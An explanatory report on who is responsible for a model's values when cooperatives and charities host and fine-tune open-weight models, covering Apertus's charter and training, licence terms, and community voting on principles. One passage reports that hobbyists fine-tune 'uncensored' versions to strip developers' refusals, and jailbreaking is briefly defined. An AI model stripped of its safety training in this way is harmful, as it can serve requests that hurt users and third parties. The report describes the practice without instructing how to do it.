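# Who is responsible for a model's values when small community organisations host and fine-tune AI

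## What it means for a community to run its own AI model

A community-run AI model is a language model that a cooperative, charity, library or similar group runs for its members on a computer it owns or rents, instead of subscribing to a commercial service such as ChatGPT. The group rarely builds its own model. It downloads one published by a company or research institute, usually adapts it, and makes it available through a chat window or another program. Several parties therefore shape every answer a member receives, and most of them have never dealt with one another. If an answer is wrong, or reflects values the members do not share, it is often unclear which party should have prevented it.

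### What the group downloads and what it can change

A language model is a large network of connections, and its weights are the numbers that set how strong each connection is, according to *Running open LLM models* by mySociety, a British charity that builds websites for dealing with government. Training means adjusting those numbers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training by the developer, the organisation that trains and releases the original model. Pre-training on huge quantities of text gives the model its general command of language. Post-training makes it follow instructions and moves its answers towards what people prefer. Post-training includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests, so a group that downloads the finished model also gets the developer's choices.

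An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers also publish the training data and methods, as the research institute AI2 does with its OLMo models. Few small groups could repeat the training, but any of them can look up what went into it.

An 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. That is more than many laptops' graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) can hold. Most small hosts therefore use a quantised copy, in which someone has rounded the weights so they take up less memory. At four bits per weight, the model needs about 4 gigabytes, and its quality tends to fall by much less than its size.

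Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it knows or how it behaves. Whoever does it is the modifier. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so small groups mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a third of the GPU memory compared with full fine-tuning. The result is a small file that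 people can share or remove, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that more and more ready-made ones are publicly available.

Two other controls don't require training the main model. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the host (whoever runs the model on a server for others to use) places before every conversation. Anyone who can edit a text file can change it. A guard model is a second model that checks requests or answers against a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight guard model that takes the policy and a piece of text and returns a judgement with its reasoning. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a version whose replies end with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. The host can rewrite the policy without retraining either model. But OpenAI acknowledges that filters trained on tens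 of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that its guard model uses considerable time and computing power. The smaller version has 20 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model a small group might want to protect.

### One question, from the tenant to the answer

In this invented example, a housing cooperative has 300 members, one paid administrator and three volunteers. It runs an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on a rented server. One volunteer fine-tuned the model on the cooperative's rulebook and past replies to tenants, and it now answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and debt.

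A tenant who is two months behind with her rent opens the cooperative's web page and asks whether she can lose her flat. A program on the server puts the system prompt before her question, with instructions to be polite, keep to the rulebook and send serious debt cases to the administrator. If the volunteers have set up document search, the program also adds the passages of the rulebook that best match the question. If they have installed a guard model, it then checks the text. The server runs the whole text through the developer's weights and the volunteer's LoRA file, which produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A guard model may check the answer too. The page then displays the answer, and the server may keep a record.

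Hypha, a technology workers' cooperative, has a working system that follows much the same path. According to *RooLLM*, the project page for Hypha's assistant, members can write to it from a web page, a command line or the group's chat rooms. The code passes each message to Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, on a GPU in Hypha's data centre. The model is hermes3, which can call tools that search the staff handbook, look up who is on holiday or manage tasks on the software site GitHub. The system also logs members' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in the chat rooms so that Hypha can judge the quality of the answers later.

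Eight parties have a hand in the tenant's answer.

| Party | What it does | In the invented cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the original model, including its safety training, and sets the licence | A company that has never heard of the cooperative |
| Modifier | Changes the released weights | The volunteer who did the fine-tuning |
| Model repository | Stores models and LoRA files and lets people download them | A site such as Hugging Face |
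| Compute supplier | Rents out the machine | A cloud company |
| Host | Runs the model, writes the system prompt, keeps the logs, can switch it off | The cooperative, in practice whichever volunteer has the password |
| Community organisation | Decides to have an assistant at all, and what it is for | The members and their board |
| Volunteers | Do the technical work, usually unpaid | Three people with other jobs |
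| Users | Ask the questions, supply the facts, act on the answers | Tenants |

One body can fill several of these roles. The cooperative is modifier, host and community organisation at once, although mostly different people vote on the assistant and maintain it. Developers have wider influence than the table suggests. Linåker and colleagues cite figures showing that Hugging Face holds almost two million models and that 1% of them account for 99% of downloads. The choices of a fairly small number of developers therefore probably affect most small hosts.

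### Why groups do it, and how few have written it up

Privacy is the reason organisations most often give for running their own model. mySociety wanted to summarise survey responses from users of WriteToThem, its site for contacting politicians. It asks respondents to leave out personal information, but enough include it that the charity did not want the data to leave its own machines, so it ran a quantised OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on a staff laptop. For a second experiment, on parliamentary debates that were already public, it rented a GPU at about $0.80 an hour. It also uses a fine-tuned Llama to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its freedom of information site.

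mySociety also wanted to be able to switch models, because a vendor can withdraw a closed model or raise its price. It found the open model slower and harder to install than OpenAI's, and had to give it more detailed instructions. The low price also depends on light use. Renting that GPU for an hour a day costs about $24 a month, while a server that has to be ready for tenants day and night would cost nearer $580. Language is another possible attraction. mySociety thinks Apertus, a Swiss model with more non-English training data, might suit the freedom of information sites that run its software in other languages.

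Hypha's reasons were similar. *The Other AI* (Andi, 2026) traces RooLLM to worries about data privacy and security and about relying on the big companies' chat products. Hypha used the tool internally for over a year before it began offering a version to other organisations (Hypha, *Introducing Rook*, 2026). The tool looks things up in an organisation's files, and Hypha promises not to train anything on them. Hypha would therefore host its customers' model without modifying it.

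The Transkribus cooperative is at the far end of the range because it trains its own models. Transkribus turns images of old handwriting into text, and users can train a custom model for a particular hand. Its owner, READ-COOP, hosts everything centrally. READ-COOP is a European cooperative whose members buy shares and vote on its direction. In *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) counted 227 members and 235,000 registered accounts in October 2024, or about one member for every thousand accounts, although a member may be a whole university. According to READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past*, the members now number more than 250 institutions and individuals. Few other organisations could do the same, because €10.6 million of European research money paid for the development before the cooperative existed.

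None of the three matches the invented housing cooperative. mySociety uses AI for background processing, Hypha's assistant serves its own staff and isn't fine-tuned on their data, and a transcription service rarely needs to advise anyone about debt. Closer matches are hard to find. Andi went to a conference on cooperative AI in Istanbul in late 2025 looking for examples and left wanting many more. A READ-COOP member there knew of no other cooperatively governed AI project. Terras and colleagues likewise call READ-COOP the only platform cooperative they have identified that develops and hosts its own AI. Most of them sit on its board, so this is partly an organisation's view of itself, and one of the paper's two peer reviewers withheld approval. Still, *The Cooperative Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on the same case, also finds little research on cooperatives and AI.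 Nobody knows how many groups run a model on an office computer, since they have no particular reason to publish.

### What hobbyists do with open models

Hobbyists have left a much larger record. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and closely read a sample of the most discussed threads (the paper gives the sample size as both 134 and 124 posts).

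Members cared less about formal definitions of openness than about what a release let them do. They wanted consistency, because unannounced changes to commercial services had broken their work. They also wanted privacy; one member used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words elsewhere. They disagreed about cost. One calculated that a large batch of text cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest supplier, while another reckoned that a new computer would need six years of constant use to pay for itself. Many saw it as a benefit that open weights let them remove the developer's refusals, which safety researchers consider a risk, and fine-tuned "uncensored" versions were popular.

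Communities adapt models by extending one another's partial work, so several people may have shaped an answer. After one member released a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, several strangers donated computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies. Quantised files often circulated without a standard test comparing them with the originals. A small group that downloads such a file may be using the work of a dozen people it has no practical way to contact.

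These were enthusiasts, and the sample favoured active threads that are now almost two years old, so the findings are weak evidence of how a charity would behave. They do suggest that the work is hard, since Lee and colleagues found people on a specialist forum complaining of a steep learning curve and scattered, complicated software. An administrator with other duties, such as collecting rent, would presumably find it harder.

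### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the tenant that the cooperative never acts on arrears of less than six months. She stops paying and ends up in court. People will ask who is responsible, and they may mean different things by it.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It separates causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility, and treats control as one of the conditions for moral responsibility. Control is worth considering separately for a downloaded model, because the party that caused a behaviour often cannot change it. This gives four questions to ask about each party: whether it caused the behaviour, whether it had control over it, whether it owes anyone an explanation,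 and whether it is legally liable.

Causing the behaviour is the easiest test to pass. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The developer's training, a misleading old reply in the fine-tuning data and a vague system prompt may each qualify. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Bad software, poor testing and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

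Control, the ability to have acted otherwise, is usually paired with knowledge as a condition for responsibility. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, takes both conditions from Aristotle, who held that the action must start with the agent and that the agent must know what he or she is doing. In the housing case, the developer and the host each have some control. The developer made the most fundamental choices, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that it cannot recall the weights once it has released them. The host can edit the prompt, remove the LoRA file or turn the server off at any time, but it cannot redo the original training and may not know what went into it.

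Responsibility includes owing the tenant an explanation. Coeckelbergh argues that people who use AI to make decisions owe reasons to those affected, however technically difficult that is. The cooperative could show the tenant its rulebook, its prompt and the log of her conversation, if somebody kept them. Nobody could fully explain why the weights produced that sentence, but the board could explain why it let a model answer questions about debt, which may be what she most wants to know.

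Legal liability means that a court or regulator can impose a penalty or order compensation. The conditions for liability vary by country. In common-law negligence, for instance, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. The cooperative or an individual can be liable, but the model cannot, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

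Porter and colleagues warn that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who becomes a "liability sink". After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. In the housing cooperative, the nearest human is a volunteer or the administrator. Porter and colleagues also offer a test for whether a duty was fair to assign. The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. Asking a volunteer with a day job to "keep the chatbot safe" probably fails on clarity and almost certainly on achievability.

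## What the original developer hands down: values, licence terms and disclaimers

The developer makes many decisions before anyone at the housing cooperative writes a prompt or trains a LoRA file. Some are built into the weights and shape how the model tends to answer. The rest are in the terms that a volunteer accepts to download the model, probably without reading them closely.

Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, is a useful example because its developers have published unusually full accounts of what they hand down. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and version 1.5 in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the newer version, lists five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, training recipes and values. Open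 values, the rare item on that list, mean that anyone can read the principles the developers wanted the model to follow.

### How Apertus got its values

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles and runs to a little over two pages. It draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The charter has since become the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Much of it would suit any assistant, such as the requirements to give accurate answers, refuse harmful requests and admit to being an AI. Other parts are recognisably political. Under Article 7, the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many people outside Switzerland, and presumably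 some inside it, would dispute that.

A charter affects a model's weights only if it is used in training. To train on it, the team first sorted its prompts into 380,537 ordinary ones and 72,698 controversial ones, meaning those that touch on moral, political, social or cultural values. The charter governed the scoring of answers only for the controversial prompts, about 16% of the total. For the rest, the team used a ready-made reward model, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The sorting was also a matter of opinion. When validators from the two universities checked a sample, they agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items.

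For each controversial prompt, five Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate answers. (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.) The team had them write in various invented personas, one of them based on the charter. An early version of Apertus added ten answers of its own. Another Qwen task followed: Qwen3-32B acted as judge. The team gave it the whole charter, the question and one answer, and asked for a rating from 1 to 9 with no explanation. Instead of a single digit, the team took an average weighted by the probability p that the judge gave to each rating:

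score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 9·p(9)

If the judge assigned a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, the answer scored 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more finely.

Only the next step changed the weights. For each answer, the team worked out q, the share of Apertus's own ten attempts that scored no higher. Training then adjusted the probability p that Apertus would give that answer, aiming for

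b·log(p_new / p_old) = q − b·log Z, where Z = b·(e^(1/b) − 1)

The setting b limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and a smaller b allows bigger moves. Its average value was about 0.03, which makes b·log Z about 0.89. Training therefore made an answer more likely only if it ranked above roughly nine in ten of the model's own attempts, and made the others less likely.

The Swiss charter therefore shaped the weights through the judgments of a Chinese company's model, Qwen3-32B. Where the charter requires neutrality, Qwen3-32B determined which answers counted as neutral, and its judgments on a subject such as the status of Taiwan might differ from those of most Swiss people. The team tested Qwen3-32B by having it make a good answer worse step by step, then checking whether its scores fell in the same order. This is decent evidence that the model can tell a careful answer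 from a worsened one, but it reveals little about political slant because the same model produced and scored the worsened answers. Any slant may be slight, and irrelevant to questions about rent and repairs, but a host could not detect it by reading the charter.

A host that picks Apertus to avoid American and Chinese models still gets some of their influence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues disclose every model they used, so the host can at least find this out.

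### How far 163 people can speak for a country

Some communities write such principles for themselves. The Swiss team wrote its charter before asking the public about it. It recruited 163 Swiss residents through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each respondent read all 11 articles in random order and said how far AI chatbots should follow each one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report the results below; the middle column adds together two of their columns.

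| Article | "Always" (%) | "Always" or "usually" (%) | Agreement, leaving out the undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2 | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87.1 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3 | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | 61.8 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
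| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6 | 90.7 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | 59.5 | 86.0 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2 | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1 | 88.5 | 95.8 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the average agreement as 97.3% and conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The figures in the last column average 96.4%, or about 91% if the undecided count as not agreeing. The sample size is also unclear. About 88% of respondents passed an attention check, which would leave about 143 people. One person in 143 is 0.7%, yet several cells in the published table are 0.5%, which requires at least 182 respondents. These discrepancies don't change the general finding that almost all respondents approved of nearly everything in the charter.

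Approval was this broad partly because of what respondents were asked. Few people object to clear and accurate answers. Respondents also gave a single reply to each finished article, which had three to nine clauses. Someone who liked consensus but wanted faster political change could not approve only half of Article 7.

A second task, in which respondents ranked the articles by importance, is more informative. These Swiss residents put knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and also ranked human agency and preventing harm highly. They ranked long-term orientation, the handling of value conflicts and collective decision-making relatively low, even though collective decision-making is the article that most resembles Swiss political tradition.

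The sample's make-up is a bigger problem than its size. A random sample of 143 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on an evenly divided question, which hardly matters when agreement exceeds 85%. But people who sign up for paid studies are not a random sample. Even a proportional sample of 143 would include only about a dozen Italian speakers, too few to show whether they disagreed with the majority. The survey supports the modest claim that the charter contains nothing that many online-study participants in Switzerland reject. The developers seem to accept that more is needed, since they plan to open the charter to revision by other institutions and communities.

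For a host in another country, the survey is no evidence of consent. The host may still be happy with the charter, but it should check the articles against its own purpose. Article 6, which had the lowest agreement rate in the Swiss survey, matters most to the housing cooperative. Under this article, the model should offer background knowledge in fields such as law and finance, but avoid advice on a specific case and send people to a qualified professional. That is prudent for a general chatbot, but a tenant with two months' arrears wants to know what will happen in her case, and the cooperative built its assistant partly to tell her.

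A host can try to counteract the training with its system prompt, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues supply a recommended one. It summarises the charter, specifies Swiss spelling for German, and includes a section on Swiss context that tells the model to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. A foreign host that copies the prompt unread gives its members Swiss values through both the weights and the prompt. Deleting those lines takes a minute, but the effect of the training remains. The prompt also introduces the assistant as Apertus, created by the Swiss AI Initiative (the universities' joint programme). A tenant who asked the unedited assistant who made it would hear about Swiss universities and a supercomputer, but not about the volunteer who fine-tuned it.

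### What the terms ask of a host

The developers release Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. It requires people who pass on a changed version to say what they changed, and offers the software "as is", without warranty. In 2025 the developers added a short usage policy, two clauses of which matter a great deal to a small host. Swiss AI's *Apertus*, the model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a download), reproduces the policy in full, dated 1 September 2025.

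One made the user an independent controller of personal data. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process information about people, and must answer to them. "Independent" meant that the host would have this role alone, not jointly with the universities. The policy acknowledged that the training data and the model might contain or generate information about identifiable individuals. If the assistant produced a stranger's address, the complaint would therefore go to the cooperative.

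The other clause was an indemnity. Users agreed to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. If the tenant who received the wrong advice about arrears sued ETH Zurich, the cooperative would have to pay for the university's lawyers and any damages under the clause. The clause had no upper limit and no exception for faults in the original training. It could not cancel liability to the tenant imposed by statute, but it moved the cost from the university to the cooperative, which had less money.

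The universities' disclaimer of liability is understandable. They give the model away, cannot see what people do with it, and might not release it at all if every misuse could lead to a claim against them. It also makes sense for a host to be responsible for the choices it controls. It is harder to justify making the host responsible for personal data in the weights, because the developers chose the training data and a host has no practical way to find and remove a particular person's data from 8 billion numbers.

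Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, filtered personal information from its training data and used a training method, the Goldfish objective, that limits word-for-word memorisation. This method worked even for texts repeated 128 times during training. In manual tests, Apertus consistently declined to give information about private individuals, although it did worse when the name resembled a well-known person's.

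The 2025 policy promised an output filter for whatever personal data remained. People could ask the universities to delete their data, and the universities would regularly publish a file of hashes reflecting those requests. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and it is hard to recover the text from the code. A host could compute hashes for each answer and block any match without holding a readable list of the people who had asked for deletion. The policy strongly advised hosts to download the file every six months.

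No filter file had appeared when version 1.5 came out in July 2026. The card for the larger 2025 model, Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, still included the line "Currently no output filter is provided" alongside the advice to apply the filter twice a year. For more than ten months, hosts had a duty concerning personal data but lacked the tool the developers had offered for it. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be achievable with the support available, and by that test this was a poor allocation.

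Version 1.5 handles deletion differently. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the new model card, the developers now aim to update the filters on their training data and release new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to install the new weights every six months. Users now accept the Apache licence and a separate usage policy in a PDF, instead of ticking a box under a policy printed on the download page. They share an email address and username, where the 2025 form asked for a name, country and affiliation. A host that upgrades therefore accepts a new document, and would do well to keep a copy of each version it has agreed to.

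Replacing the weights puts more of the work on the developer, the only party able to do it properly. But version 1.5 was made by training version 1.0 further, so leaving a document out of the new data does not guarantee that the model has lost what it learned from that document earlier. A host that has fine-tuned the model also cannot simply swap files. Its volunteer trained the LoRA tables to correct the old weights, and they may work less well with the new ones or fail to load. Somebody has to retrain them and test the answers again twice a year without pay.

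In a further safety disclaimer, Hernández-Cano and colleagues advise against deploying Apertus without extensive adaptation to the intended use and additional testing. They left resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) out of their manual tests. They found Apertus less reliable at resisting false medical claims in languages with little training data, but released it because it did much better on this than other open-weight models. That seems reasonable for a research release, but a charity might choose Apertus because it covers a small language, where this known weakness is greatest.

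### What hosts add

Most Apertus users reach it through somebody else's service, and each service adds its own choices. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit project, calls itself the model's official international deployer. Its team has received grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation, according to Metagov, a nonprofit research lab. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes a free chat site that runs on donated computing power. The utility sets one national system prompt for Switzerland and another for Singapore, where it offers a different model, SEA-LION. It invites people to decide as a community what the prompt should contain, but does not explain how.

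Amazon supplies another layer, a commercial filtering service called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails that checks each request and blocks prohibited topics. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* (Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues) is a post by staff of Amazon and Intel and Public AI's founder about the system they built for the launch. The post is promotional and does not list the blocked topics, but there is no obvious reason to doubt its description of the filter. A Swiss user who gets a refusal may have run into the charter, the national prompt or the filter, and would struggle to tell which from the chat window. Anyone can inspect the charter, and Public AI publishes its own software, but Amazon's filter is proprietary.

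The two accounts also differ on where users' conversations go. Jourdan and colleagues write that Amazon's data centres in Zurich kept users' data within Swiss jurisdiction. Public AI describes a system that sends requests to computers donated by partners, whichever country they are in. Each account could be true of a different part of the service or a different month. A charity that wanted its members' questions to stay in one country would have to ask which account applied to them.

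Current AI, an international partnership formed at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, chose Apertus for its experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat. Its designers built the chatbot in seven weeks and made several decisions about values. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete their data with one click. These decisions fit the charter well, especially Article 11, but Current AI made them.

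EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* celebrates the launch of the chatbot, Alpha Chat, and ends by stating that EPFL neither operates it nor manages its deployment or user data. The article also quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, who describes a model that anyone can build on "without asking permission". The two statements are consistent, because if builders need no permission, EPFL may never hear of most of them and can hardly supervise their services. But EPFL's disclaimer covers only the running of the service. It leaves open who should be responsible if Alpha Chat gives a bad answer because of the original training.

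Bajour, a local online news outlet in Basel, is the closest of these hosts to a community organisation. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour runs Apertus on its own premises or hardware it controls to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Bajour has also built a tool that searches years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, traces politicians' positions and looks for contradictions between their statements and later actions. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor there, values knowing what the newsroom is building on.

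The tool shows how a small host can take on several responsibilities at once. If it wrongly reported that a named politician had reversed her position, and an editor published that, the cause might be the model, the search software or a badly scanned transcript. Bajour would have designed the tool, run it and published the result. Under the 2025 terms, it would also be the controller of the politician's data and would have to indemnify the universities. Bajour has control over most of this, since an editor can check a transcript before publication. It is also making its tools available to other newsrooms through We.Publish, a shared publishing system. Newsrooms that adopt them would depend on Bajour's choices much as Bajour depends on those of the Apertus team.

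### How terms get lost on the way down

An indemnity is a promise by whoever accepted it, and a model can be passed on to people who never did. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative (the body that maintains the definition of open source), one participant argued that the usage policy binds only the people who agree to it. On this view, if someone downloads the model and republishes it unchanged under Apache 2.0, later recipients need to comply only with Apache. This is a forum post, not a court ruling, but the argument follows the ordinary logic of contracts. A careful host that downloads the model from the official page therefore takes on an indemnity that it might have avoided by using a republished copy.

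A volunteer looking for a working copy of Apertus might download one that keeps the step at which users accept the licence and the usage policy, or one that removes it. *apertus v1.5 8b text*, by andreasmartin, is a version of Apertus 1.5 without the parts that handle images and sound. It is useful because the official version required specially modified software when it came out. Its page keeps the acceptance step, lists every change to the files, and says that the outputs were not fully compared with the original's. *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated*, adamo1139's copy of the 2025 model, reprints the policy but removes the acceptance step, which it calls a violation of privacy.

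Other developers ask for less, or for something different. OpenAI's policy for its gpt-oss models, as quoted by a participant in the same discussion, essentially requires users to comply with the law. Meta's Llama has its own licence, of a kind written specifically for machine-learning models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Label* that such licences prohibit particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. A cooperative should check the prohibited uses before choosing a model, because a licence can rule out a purpose that the model would handle well.

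Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often people keep such conditions when they reuse one another's work. They traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub that uses the model. They sorted the licence labels at each step into seven categories by the obligations each licence imposes.

In 91,067 of the chains, or 39%, an upstream component had no known licence but a later one had a definite licence, which implied a permission that nobody had established. A few widely used datasets caused most of these cases. ImageNet-1K, a standard image dataset, has no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it in the sample do.

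Licence conditions also disappeared where every step had a licence label. Permissive licences such as Apache survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while no category with stronger obligations reached 7%. Licences written for machine learning carried over from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts how it can be used. Of the 321 applications in the sample that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 dropped the restrictive label.

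Jewitt and colleagues recorded licence labels and did not judge their legal validity. Lawyers still disagree about whether a model inherits the licence of its training data, so a missing label does not always mean a broken obligation. The study also covers only popular models that declare their training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare it. Most importantly for small hosts, the study follows chains from dataset to model to application, not from an original model to fine-tuned versions of it. Hobbyists who fine-tune and quantise models probably don't keep much better records, but this study does not show whether they do.

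Jewitt and colleagues advise anyone adopting a model to check the sources it was built from by hand, since no tool does so automatically across both sites. For a volunteer, that could mean reading the pages of 20 datasets. Apertus is easier to check than most models because its developers publish the data and the scripts that prepared it. Even so, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the training data summary required by European law a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, mainly because the developers declared that they had used web crawlers but gave no details of how.

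## How a community chooses values and puts them into a model

A cooperative that would rather not follow a charter from Switzerland has to choose its own values and then get its model to follow them. A group can do one well and the other badly. For example, members may agree on sensible principles that the model doesn't follow, or a skilled volunteer can make the model follow principles that no other member has seen.

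### Voting on principles

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology, sets out a method in *Community Models* for small groups to choose values and put them into a model. Its web tool lets a group's members write a constitution, a list of principles for checking or training a model. Any member can propose a principle, such as "The AI should understand and respect local cultural norms", and the others vote on it. A principle passes only if it has high support in every group of like-minded voters.

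The voting runs on Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan's government used when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the program groups participants by their votes. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then reduces the table to a flat map on which people who voted alike sit close together. The program divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.

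For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

P = (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 make P equal one half when nobody has voted and stop a handful of votes from producing a probability of 0 or 1. The group-aware consensus score is the product of P over all the groups.

Suppose 140 people vote in the housing cooperative, and Polis divides them into groups of 100 and 40. Two proposals each win 90 votes.

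| Proposal | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 40 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind tenants of their arrears in every conversation | 80 | 10 | 81/102 × 11/42 | 0.21 |
| Offer the administrator's phone number in every conversation | 64 | 26 | 65/102 × 27/42 | 0.41 |

Both would win an ordinary vote with 64%. The second scores almost twice as high because its support is spread evenly across the groups, while only a quarter of the smaller group supported the first.

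Somebody still has to decide what score is high enough. An earlier American experiment used a cut-off of 0.723, which would exclude both proposals. That cut-off requires about 85% agreement in each group when there are two groups and about 94% when there are five, so a cooperative that copied it would set a much stricter test if Polis found more groups among its members.

The method also gives odd results with few voters, so a community of 30 would probably do better to hold a meeting. If the members fall into groups of 24 and 6, one dissenter in the smaller group lowers a statement's score to 0.721, which is enough to block it even when everyone else agrees. With three dissenters in the larger group instead, the statement would still be accepted. Choosing "pass" lowers the score as much as disagreeing, so one member of the smaller group who found the wording confusing could also block the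 statement.

### What a thousand Americans asked for

The earlier experiment had far more money and expertise than a small group could find. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic asked 1,002 US adults to write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

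Moderators cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought a constitution could not make a model do. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for that last reason. A model with access to email could now do this, so a group repeating the exercise might want to put that statement to a vote.

Huang and colleagues wanted the public constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, so that the existing training method would work. They took the highest-scoring statements until they reached 95 ideas, and the last one scored about 0.723, which became the cut-off. The cut-off therefore doesn't indicate how much agreement a principle should have before it binds anyone.

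About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The team reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". It then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

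The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine kinds of social stereotype in a standard test. The two scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

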